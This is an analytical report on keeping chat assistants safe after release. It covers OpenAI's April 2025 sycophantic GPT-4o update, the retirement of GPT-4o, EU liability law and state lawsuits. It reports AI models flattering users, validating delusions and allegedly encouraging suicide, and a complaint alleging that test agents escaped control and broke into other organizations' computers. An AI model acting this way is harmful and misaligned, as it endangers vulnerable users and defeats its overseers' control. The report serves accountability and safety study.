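Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot what they would tell nobody else, and the assistant may be able to calm them or persuade them to get help. If they expect to be reported to the police, they may say nothing, and this is the hardest harm of reporting to see. Therapists have faced this conflict since the 1970s, when the *Tarasoff* case in California established that they may have to act to protect a person their patient threatens. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask another question before deciding, while a reviewer at a chatbot company usually has only the text.

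Nobody appears to have measured how many users hold back for fear of being reported. OpenAI's policy of not reporting self-harm limits the damage, because users who show signs of suicidal planning far outnumber the few hundred it reports in a quarter for threats to others. Most people who confide in ChatGPT about a crisis have little reason to fear being reported to the police, provided they know what OpenAI reports. If a company keeps its reporting threshold secret, it scares off people it would never have reported.

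## Keeping safeguards working after release

An assistant may change after its release tests, even if the company monitors its chats well. Safety maintenance is the continuing work of testing, updating, restricting or withdrawing an assistant while the public is using it. Until recently, companies decided for themselves how much of this work to do, but a new European liability law makes it expensive to neglect.

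### Why a test result expires

A test score applies only to the configuration tested, and companies keep changing the configurations of their models. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness during the model's first year in ChatGPT, each with new post-training, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A company can also change the rules it trains a model to follow, as plaintiffs in American lawsuits allege OpenAI did with its rules on self-harm.

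New features can change how an assistant behaves even if the model stays the same. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. When OpenAI retires a model, users' old conversations continue on a newer one, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The newer model may therefore take over a context full of replies that a different model wrote. Tests that start every conversation from scratch can't show how well it handles such a context.

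The number of users and what they use an assistant for also change after release. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. The service had 500 million weekly users at the time and now has more than a billion, so the same failure rate would produce about twice as many failures. Some users also look for ways around safeguards and share what they find, and test conversations written a year ago don't include the newer methods.

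### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness and safety, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

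A simplified example shows how this can happen. Let r₁ be a reply's score on the primary signal, r₂ its score for user approval, and w₁ and w₂ the weights that training gives them:

total reward = w₁ · r₁ + w₂ · r₂

Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user approval. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery costs the model 0.4 points, so training discourages it. If one change shifts the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, flattery still costs 0.1 points. A further shift of the same size, to 0.6 and 0.4, makes flattery gain 0.2 points, and training begins to encourage it. Engineers who tested either shift separately would have seen no problem. (The numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its weights.)

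The update then passed OpenAI's release tests. Automated evaluations of its behavior generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. Those results looked good too, but the test was badly suited to finding sycophancy because people tend to like flattery. Thumbs-up ratings had helped push the model toward agreeing with users, and OpenAI then counted the same kind of rating as evidence that the update had improved the model.

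The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users seeking dangerous help. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying emotional reliance. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good scores and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

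Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behavior clearly contradicted the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which has a section on sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had a rule against the behavior but no release test to check whether the model followed it.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the faulty model for two to five days. OpenAI has not said how many of them were in crisis during that period or what the model told them.

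OpenAI's shorter first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer account came with new release rules, under which behavioral problems, including deception, unreliability and problems with personality, can block a launch even if the only evidence is an expert's impression and the A/B test looks good. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

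OpenAI kept at least part of its promise to test more widely, since by October 2025 it was publishing scores for emotional reliance. The new rules still leave the decision to the company's judgment and set no failure rate at which it must stop. The rollback only restored the earlier GPT-4o. Most of the conversations that Moore and colleagues collected from people who said a chatbot had harmed them were with some version of GPT-4o, so restoring the earlier version did not make the model safe.

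### A maintenance cycle

The episode suggests a few things a company should arrange before it needs them. It should keep the previous version ready to run, have someone on duty at weekends with the authority to restore it, and decide in advance what will trigger each response:

| What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|
| It plans a new model, system prompt, filter or memory feature | Repeats the full set of long-conversation tests before release |
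| Three months pass without a major change | Tests again with new conversations based on recent use and manipulation |
| Reviewers or users report a new kind of failure | Adds it to the tests and checks how common it is |
| Failures rise after an update | Rolls back first and investigates afterward |
| Failures are concentrated in one group of users or one feature | Restricts that group's access or turns the feature off |
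| Failures stay above the release threshold after a rollback or restriction | Withdraws the assistant |

The three-month interval is a judgment call, and a service for teenagers or people in crisis should test more often. A company should also test the combination of changes it will release, because OpenAI's changes had each looked good separately.

Changing the system prompt is useful in an emergency because it takes effect quickly and needs no new training. It is not a lasting fix, because the model keeps whatever tendency it has learned and the prompt's influence may fade in a long conversation.

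Some updates repair one safeguard and damage another, so a rollback can bring back an old danger. If the new version handles conversations about suicide better but flatters users more, the company may do better to keep that version and restrict the conversations in which flattery does the most harm. The company needs separate results for each kind of failure to make this choice.

### A doubling that a standard test misses

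A regression test compares a new version with an old one to see whether anything got worse. Suppose the old version fails in 10 of 2,000 simulated conversations and the new one in 20 of 2,000. The failure rate has doubled, from 0.5% to 1%. To check whether chance could explain the difference, statisticians divide it by its standard error, the amount by which such differences typically vary by luck:

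z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

= (0.010 − 0.005) / √(0.0075 × 0.9925 × 0.001) ≈ 1.83

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, p is the rate in both samples combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of conversations. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so this difference is not significant. A release manager could truthfully report "no significant increase in failures" even though failures had doubled.

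This report would be misleading, because the data fit both no change and a tripling of the failure rate. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a decrease of 0.03 percentage points to an increase of 1.03. The result also depends on which test the company uses. The new version passes a test for a change in either direction, which has a limit of 1.96, but fails a test only for deterioration, which has a limit of 1.645. The company should therefore choose the test before seeing the results.

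The underlying problem is that 2,000 conversations per version are too few. If the true rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%, a test of this size produces a significant result only about 45% of the time. To detect the doubling 80% of the time, the company needs:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 4,700 conversations per version

(The 0.84 corresponds to the 80%.) Rarer failures require much larger tests. Detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.1% takes about 47,000 conversations per version.

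A company can learn more from a small test by running both versions on the same 2,000 scenarios and recording which ones each version fails. Suppose the new version repeats all ten of the old version's failures and adds ten more. Every result that changed is then worse. If the two versions were equally safe, the chance of all ten changes going in the same direction would be about 1 in 500. If the new version instead fixes the ten old failures and fails in 20 other scenarios, the evidence is about as weak as before.

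The standard test also puts the burden of proof in the wrong place for most updates. The versions are presumed equal unless there is evidence of a difference, so a company can pass by running a small test. A non-inferiority test instead requires the company to show that the new version is not worse by more than a fixed margin, such as 0.25 percentage points. In the example, the increase could plausibly be as high as about 0.95 points, so the update fails. It would fail even if each version had 10 failures, because the increase could still be as high as 0.37 points. With equal failure rates, the company would need about 4,300 conversations per version to pass.

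Waiting for proof is reasonable when an update makes the assistant friendlier or cheaper to run, since users lose little by the delay. It is less reasonable for an urgent safety fix, because waiting leaves people with a version already known to be dangerous. A rollback also needs less evidence than a release because it is easy to reverse. With a z of 1.83, a company should already return to the old version while it runs more conversations.

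Small increases can also add up over several updates. If each of five updates raises the failure rate by 20%, the rate rises from 0.5% to about 1.24%, and a test that compares each version only with the previous one will probably miss every increase. The company should therefore also compare each new version with a fixed older one.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

Withdrawing a model can hurt people too, as OpenAI learned with GPT-4o. The model was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, until GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, users protested, and within days the company promised to keep it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 (Wu, 2026).

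In its notice two weeks earlier, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models offered more of the warmth people had missed. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so the real number may have been several times higher. The percentage also understates demand because most users had no access to the model.

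More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, and one woman told the BBC that she had wept over the "death" of her AI husband (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*). Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzes 1,482 posts about the first removal and finds signs of personal attachment in 402 (27%). Many objections were more practical, such as that OpenAI had disrupted people's work or taken away a choice they had paid for. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o and found similar objections, along with doubts about whether the newer models were adequate replacements. People who were glad to see GPT-4o go had little reason to use that hashtag, so neither study shows what users in general wanted.

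A clinical psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users could grieve as they would for a friend, while people in good mental health would probably cope. She also thought socially isolated or neurodivergent users could benefit from practicing conversation with a friendly chatbot. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. If that is right, the protests come partly from the problem that retirement is meant to solve.

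Both views support withdrawing a model gradually and helping those who find it hard, unless the model is dangerous enough to require immediate removal. OpenAI was less careful. At the launch of GPT-5, it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy in the demonstration, which was tactless toward people who regarded it as a companion. Days later, OpenAI gave the older model back to paying users who wanted it, presumably including many of those most attached to it. In late August, with GPT-4o available again, the company said GPT-5 was better than that model at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. A company that withdraws a model for safety should decide beforehand what evidence would justify bringing it back, because popularity alone isn't enough to decide this.

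OpenAI did not present the final retirement as a safety measure. GPT-4o remained available through the API, which lets other companies and individuals build on OpenAI's models, and some users used it to set up their own versions. Removing a model from ChatGPT does not protect people who use it through other apps.

### How long support should last

Recent notice periods vary widely. GPT-4o's users had 15 days' notice. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for May 2026 list 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, a reasoning model. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it cited improvements in GPT-5.1, among other models. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT less than four weeks after GPT-4o, so anyone who had switched to it for its warmth soon had to switch again.

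A company should continue safety maintenance until the last user loses access to the model, including users who reach it through the API, however much notice it gives before withdrawal. Notice can be short if the model is dangerous, and should be long if the company only wants to save money. A full set of tests costs about the same for a thousand users as for a hundred million, so the cost per user rises as people leave. The company is then tempted to stop testing an old model when its remaining users are the ones most attached to it. If it can't afford the tests, it should withdraw the model.

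Regulators could require companies to publish an end date for each model's safety maintenance and to shut off access by then. A fixed minimum period, such as five years, would suit chat assistants badly because it could keep an old model in use after a safer one had replaced it.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The original text gave the date as December 9, which the EU corrected in May 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to earlier products, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software.

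Article 4 lists software as a product. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, include AI systems and software that people use over the internet, so a cloud-based chat assistant qualifies. But the recitals also say that information, such as e-books and media files, is not a product, and a chatbot company may argue that its assistant's replies are only information. The better reading is probably that a claim concerns the software that produced the reply, since the recitals expressly hold manufacturers responsible for products designed so that they can develop unexpected behavior. No court has yet decided this.

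**Psychological injury.** Compensation covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health." The recitals define this as a medically certified condition that affects a person's general health and could require treatment. Psychosis or depression caused by a defective assistant could qualify, but ordinary sadness over a retired model would not.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public may expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and the product's ability to keep learning. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as predictable misuse by children, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. This makes it hard for a company to rely on terms of use that forbid users from manipulating the assistant or using it for therapy.

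A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault, which could apply to an adult who deliberately worked around a safeguard. A third party's actions do not reduce it, so if someone used a defective assistant to prepare an attack, the company could not pay the victims less because the attacker was also to blame. The victims would still have to show that the defect helped cause their injuries.

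Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose this defense if the defect was within their control and came from software, an update or the lack of an update "necessary to maintain safety". A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates. A company that runs a cloud-based assistant can update it at any time, so the company remains responsible if an update weakens a safeguard a year after release.

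The rule on missing updates is less clear. The recitals discuss it mainly in connection with cybersecurity and state that the directive creates no duty to provide updates. The duty to supply security updates is in another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, as Prighter's *Recital 31* shows. Since September, that act has also required manufacturers to give early warning of an actively exploited security flaw within 24 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). An assistant that gives way after 50 messages may not have a security flaw in this sense. But the liability article refers to safety in general, so a company that knowingly leaves such a weakness unrepaired takes a considerable legal risk.

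Companies also have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while they controlled the product. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company itself knew. This defense looks weak for safeguards that fail in long conversations, because OpenAI and several research groups have publicly described how that happens. A safer later version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so companies needn't avoid improvements for fear of admitting fault.

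A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult with only a chat log. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. According to the recitals, the company may also have to compile new documents from information it already holds. In a case about an update like the one in April 2025, a claimant could ask for the expert testers' comments as well as the results of the successful A/B test.

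The directive also lets courts presume some facts unless the company disproves them:

| What the court finds | What it presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
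| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption will probably matter most for chat assistants. Claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. They must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, and suicide usually has several causes, so the presumption will not apply automatically.

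**Older assistants.** An assistant first released in 2027 clearly falls under the new rules. For one already on the market, much depends on whether an update is a "substantial modification", which makes it a new product from that date. Unless product safety rules set another standard, an update qualifies only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or changes or increases an existing one. Replacing the underlying model could meet this test, but a routine correction would not. Companies might try to avoid meeting it by writing a risk assessment that covers almost any update, and courts will have to decide whether that works.

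**National adoption.** EU countries must write the directive into their own laws by December 9, 2026, and many will be late. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's overview, counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. Germany has since passed its law and published it on October 27, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by December 4.

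Someone injured in a country that misses the deadline will generally have to sue under that country's existing law, because a directive doesn't directly bind private companies. National rules will also differ somewhat. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not allow the defense that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany keeps it for most products. The directive leaves negligence claims against companies to national law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were still divided in October over whether to revive separate liability rules for AI.

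Retiring a model doesn't end liability for harm it has already caused. An injured person must sue within three years of learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and normally within ten years of the product reaching the market. For injuries that emerge slowly, the ten-year limit rises to 25. A company therefore has good reason to keep its test results and update records long after it retires a model.

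### Open-weight models after release

OpenAI could roll back its April update because the model ran on computers it controlled. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because people who have downloaded the model can keep using it, remove its safeguards and pass it on. The developer can publish a safer version, warn about the old one and stop offering it for download, but people who already have the old version don't have to switch.

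A fault in such a model can therefore remain in use for years instead of days, so the developer should set a stricter release threshold. The developer can also offer the model as a hosted service for a few months before publishing the weights, to find problems that its tests missed. After publication, a public list of known failures and a set of regression tests would help companies that run the model to maintain it.

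Unlike customers of a closed model, these companies have the weights, so they can repair the model or intervene in its internal activity, as Lu and colleagues did when they capped activations in Qwen and Llama. The companies can also keep one version unchanged, so no developer's update will surprise them. But a small firm may lack the expertise for such repairs, and it should not offer a companion chatbot that it can't test or fix.

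The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A business that builds such software into its own product is liable for defects in the software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. How this applies to a large company that gives away model weights is less clear. Under the directive's recitals, open-source software has openly shared source code that anyone may freely use, change and redistribute. Some open-weight models may not qualify because they come without their training code or with restrictions on use. A court could also find a commercial activity if a company publishes a free model to attract customers to its paid services.

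If the exclusion doesn't apply, courts will have to decide how long the developer controls the model. The developer can still publish updates, which suggests it still has control. But it can't install them on other people's computers, and the recitals exempt manufacturers when the supply or installation of a security update is beyond their control. A developer that promptly publishes a good fix should therefore be in a much stronger legal position than one that abandons its model. Anyone who substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and then offers it to others is liable as its manufacturer. That could include a company that fine-tunes a model for companionship and weakens its safeguards, even by accident.

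## Telling users and regulators what can fail

A company that knows its safeguards weaken in long conversations may need months to fix them. Until then, users and parents can take precautions only if they know about the weakness. What companies disclose is now also a legal question, because at least ten American states have sued OpenAI over what it told the public about ChatGPT's safety.

### What a useful disclosure contains

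Regulators, and businesses choosing a model, need figures they can check and compare. The table gives sample entries for an imaginary assistant, beside what OpenAI and Anthropic do now:

| Item | Sample entry | Current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation lengths tested | 3,000 conversations of 100 turns, with results at turns 1, 10, 50 and 100 | OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra plots one set of multi-turn results by number of attempts, not by turn |
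| Failure rate for each harm | Suicide and self-harm: 2 failed conversations in 3,000, so the true rate could be as high as 0.21% | OpenAI's October 2025 addendum gives scores by type of harm but not by conversation length |
| Known weak points | Replies to users with delusions become less safe after about 40 turns | Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that two new models had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide |
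| Changes since the last version | New memory feature; the same judge scored both versions on the same conversations | OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones |
| Channel for reports | A form for users, relatives and people named in chats, with an answer from a person within two days | A woman suing OpenAI says it failed to act on her notice of abuse |

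System cards already contain much of this information. The biggest omission is results broken down by conversation length. Failure rates should also cover whole conversations, because even an accurate rate for single replies can make a risky assistant look safe.

The company should not publish the test conversations, because people could learn from them how to manipulate the assistant and developers could train on the test. It can show them to regulators and outside testers in confidence. Disclosing that replies get worse after 40 turns would let parents know that an all-evening chat is a reason for concern, and it would help manipulators very little, since a persistent one would keep going anyway.

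Few users will read a system card, so they need a short warning that they can act on, shown when it matters. Microsoft came close to this in 2023 when it explained why it had capped Bing sessions. A general notice that an assistant makes mistakes is less useful because it doesn't tell users that the risk can grow as they keep talking.

### Florida's complaint

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which also names Sam Altman as a defendant, mainly alleges that OpenAI promised safety that ChatGPT lacked.

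As evidence of the promise, Florida cites OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and posts assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. It also describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm, and posts that present it as a way to manage health care. The state alleges that this advertising never mentions that ChatGPT can be wrong. Florida's consumer protection law covers any "representation, omission, or practice that is likely to mislead" a reasonable consumer to that person's detriment. The state could therefore win over what OpenAI left out, even if everything in the advertisements was true.

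Florida also calls OpenAI's conduct unfair. Unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that the product's benefits don't outweigh. The state argues that people can't avoid the dangers because OpenAI makes no effort to disclose them. A clear disclosure would weaken this argument for adult users, but not for bystanders such as the victims of a shooting.

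The law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as one. Florida says that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If each of a million users counted as a violation, the maximum would be:

1,000,000 × $10,000 = $10 billion

If the court instead counted 100 misleading advertisements, the maximum would be $1 million. Florida also wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and to declare the chatbot's sale and marketing a public nuisance, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a summary by the privacy group EPIC.

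These are allegations, and their support varies. The state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else "upon information and belief." Many of its accounts of deaths and violence come from news articles or other people's lawsuits. OpenAI's statement about its mission expresses an aim, and a court may find it too vague to be false. The state also alleges that ChatGPT has no way to verify ages, but doesn't mention the age estimation OpenAI had introduced in January.

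The charge about testing is more specific. Florida alleges that OpenAI told the public its testing was adequate, but cut the testing of GPT-4o from months to one week to launch a day before a competing Google model. Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who wanted more time. OpenAI's internal records could prove or disprove this, so the testing charge is a better basis for a case than a slogan would be.

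### Eight more states, and OpenAI's answer

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states coordinated and used the same lawyers, and that the suits contain long identical passages. The suits are therefore not eight independent investigations, although the courts could reach different conclusions.

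The main charge is again that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. The states cite the 12+ or 13+ age rating OpenAI claimed for its app and a pledge of computing power for safety research that they say it did not keep. They also accuse the company of not adequately disclosing known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), and seek changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, according to the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026).

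Texas followed on October 23. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to bar minors from ChatGPT and appoint an expert who would have to approve new models. The expert would presumably see test results that OpenAI does not publish, and could stop a release because of them.

OpenAI answered the eight states in a public statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, that many other AI products lack. It added that "no system can be perfect" and that it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company."

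The statement describes what OpenAI has built but doesn't address whether its safety claims were true when it made them. Some of the protections are recent. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, more than two months after Florida sued, so its launch isn't evidence that earlier assurances to parents were accurate. Parents need to know how often the system fails and in what circumstances, even though no system is perfect. OpenAI may make stronger arguments in court than in a statement to reporters.

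### What a disclaimer did in *Walters v. OpenAI*

A general warning helped OpenAI win a defamation case. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a man sued over false statements that ChatGPT had generated, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), reports that the court found no reasonable person could have taken ChatGPT's output as fact, given its disclaimers and warnings. The court also found that OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce false output showed that it had been neither negligent nor malicious.

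The ruling gives companies a good reason to warn users and to keep records of their safety work. But it doesn't bind courts in other states, and its reasoning about disclaimers fits defamation much better than self-harm. A defamatory statement damages someone's reputation because readers take it as fact, so a disclaimer can remove the basis of the claim. Encouragement to a suicidal person can do harm without stating any fact.

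The disclaimer may even help the states. Florida quotes Altman's promotion of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket." If no reasonable person could take ChatGPT's output as fact, the disclaimer contradicts advertisements that recommend it for health care. OpenAI can reply that human experts make mistakes too, and that people can use an imperfect tool sensibly. That reply is convincing for a recipe or a spreadsheet, where users can easily check the result, but much less so for medical advice.

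### Warnings to children and people in crisis

A warning only protects people who can understand it and act on it. Florida cites research finding that 9% of children aged eight or nine used AI chatbots. We can't expect an eight-year-old to judge which replies to distrust, so the company has to warn parents and make the assistant safe even for a child who ignores every notice. Florida also alleges that people can start chatting without an account, before they or their parents have seen any terms of use.

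Adults who read a warning can still come to trust the assistant more than the warning. The Florida Attorney General describes Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT allegedly persuaded over several weeks that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. Brooks repeatedly asked whether the discovery was real. ChatGPT allegedly replied that it was not role-playing and that "you're not hallucinating this." Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, later examined the logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%.

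A general warning is meant to make users question the assistant's answers. Brooks did question them, but he put his questions to the assistant that was misleading him. A warning for someone in this position should direct them to a person outside the conversation, such as a relative, a doctor or a crisis counselor. It should also come from the app's interface instead of the model, because a model that has agreed with a user for weeks may give them reasons to ignore the warning.

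Even a well-designed warning relies on the user to act on it, and some users may be unable to. Someone planning suicide may not want help, and someone with a delusion may not believe that anything is wrong. For these users, a warning can supplement working safeguards but can't excuse safeguards that fail.

### When an admission becomes evidence

Companies have a legal reason to avoid disclosing their models' weaknesses, because states can quote those disclosures in court. Florida cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 to show that the company knew about ChatGPT's dangers. The report acknowledged that unsafe input could lead the model to give "advice on committing crimes," which is the sort of weakness a developer ought to disclose.

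Plaintiffs can also stretch a narrow admission. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous," but it was describing only the short-lived update of April 2025. Florida applies the quotation to the model that several harmed people had used, including Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide more than a week before OpenAI released that update. Earlier versions of GPT-4o may also have been sycophantic, but this admission doesn't prove it.

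Florida's factual allegations omit OpenAI's August 2025 statement about long conversations, the admission that would help the state most. That statement comes much closer than the GPT-4 report to describing how an assistant could fail someone like Brooks, and it would be strong evidence of what the company knew from that date on.

California's suit of November 2026 shows the same problem in a different setting. It concerns AI agents, not chats, that escaped from OpenAI's tests and broke into other organizations' computers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses OpenAI's own admission to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. California also accuses the company of stonewalling and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, so both disclosing failures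 and withholding information carry legal risk.

OpenAI had sounded more cooperative in June, when a coalition of state attorneys general asked it for information on a wide range of topics. The company said it would "engage constructively with their offices," according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

Admitting a weakness can also protect a company, since it is hard to deceive people who already know about it, but this depends on where the admission appears. A state can use a technical report to prove what OpenAI knew, but OpenAI can hardly argue that a teenager had read it. A company that discloses a weakness in a technical report but not in the app therefore takes on most of the legal risk of disclosure and gets little of the protection.

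### Protected reporting and mandatory disclosure

A simple comparison shows what a change in the law would have to achieve. Let D be the expected legal cost of disclosing a weakness, S the cost if the company hides it and it comes out later, and q the chance that it does. Hiding the weakness is cheaper when:

q · S < D

If disclosure would cost $10 million and discovered concealment would cost $40 million, a company that cares only about money stays silent whenever the chance of discovery is below 25%. Lawmakers can change this by making disclosure less expensive, making discovered concealment more expensive, or making discovery more likely.

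**Protected reporting** lowers D. If a company told a regulator about a failure, plaintiffs could not use the report as evidence against the company. The protection should cover only the report, so that an injured family could still obtain the chat logs and test results and use them to prove its case. A company should also lose the protection if its report was false or it failed to act on the problem within a fixed time. Without these limits, a company could report every weakness to keep the evidence out of court. Even with them, the public would learn nothing from a confidential report unless the regulator published a summary.

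Mandatory disclosure raises S by adding a penalty for concealment. It would also help candid companies, since a developer that publishes its failure rates now looks worse than a rival that publishes nothing. If every company had to report the same measures, buyers could compare them. OpenAI's request for industry-wide rules is reasonable on this point, though it is not a defense against the charge that the company has already misled people.

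Outside audits and legal protection for employees who report problems both raise q. In an open letter that Florida quotes, former employees warned that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight." Audits would also discourage a company from using easy tests to meet a disclosure rule, provided the auditor chose some of the test conversations.

The duties in three state laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, include publication, incident reporting and audits. Whether such a duty covers harm to one user in conversation depends on how the law defines a reportable incident. A definition limited to events that injure many people at once would exclude suicides after long chats, however many there were.

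Incident reports are poorly suited to this kind of harm, even under a broader definition. A company often won't know that a user has died, and a single chat log is rarely enough to establish the cause. Regulators would learn more if companies regularly reported how often safeguards fail in long conversations, and also reported each death or serious injury they learned about.

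## Deciding who answers for harm in American courts

The states suing OpenAI mainly object to what the company told the public. Injured users and bereaved families sue over the harm itself under tort law, which determines when one party must pay for another's injury. Judges have developed most of this law state by state, so courts in Florida and California can answer the same question differently. No American jury appears to have decided whether a chat assistant caused a death. The main rulings so far come from early stages of lawsuits, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

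### Two readings of Adam Raine's chats

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that they claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They say ChatGPT started as a homework assistant and over several months became Adam's "confidant and therapist." Courthouse News' *'Suicide coach'* reports their allegation that it encouraged him to take his life and gave him detailed instructions.

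In their *First Amended Complaint*, the parents also allege that OpenAI loosened its own rules. They say that ChatGPT was earlier instructed to refuse to discuss self-harm, that OpenAI told it in May 2024 to stay in such conversations, and that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide from the list of subjects it had to refuse. By the family's count, Adam sent a few dozen messages a day in January 2025, 1.6% of them with self-harm content. In April, the month he died, he sent about 300 a day, and the share had risen to 17%. The timing is consistent with the family's theory, but also with his illness getting worse for other reasons.

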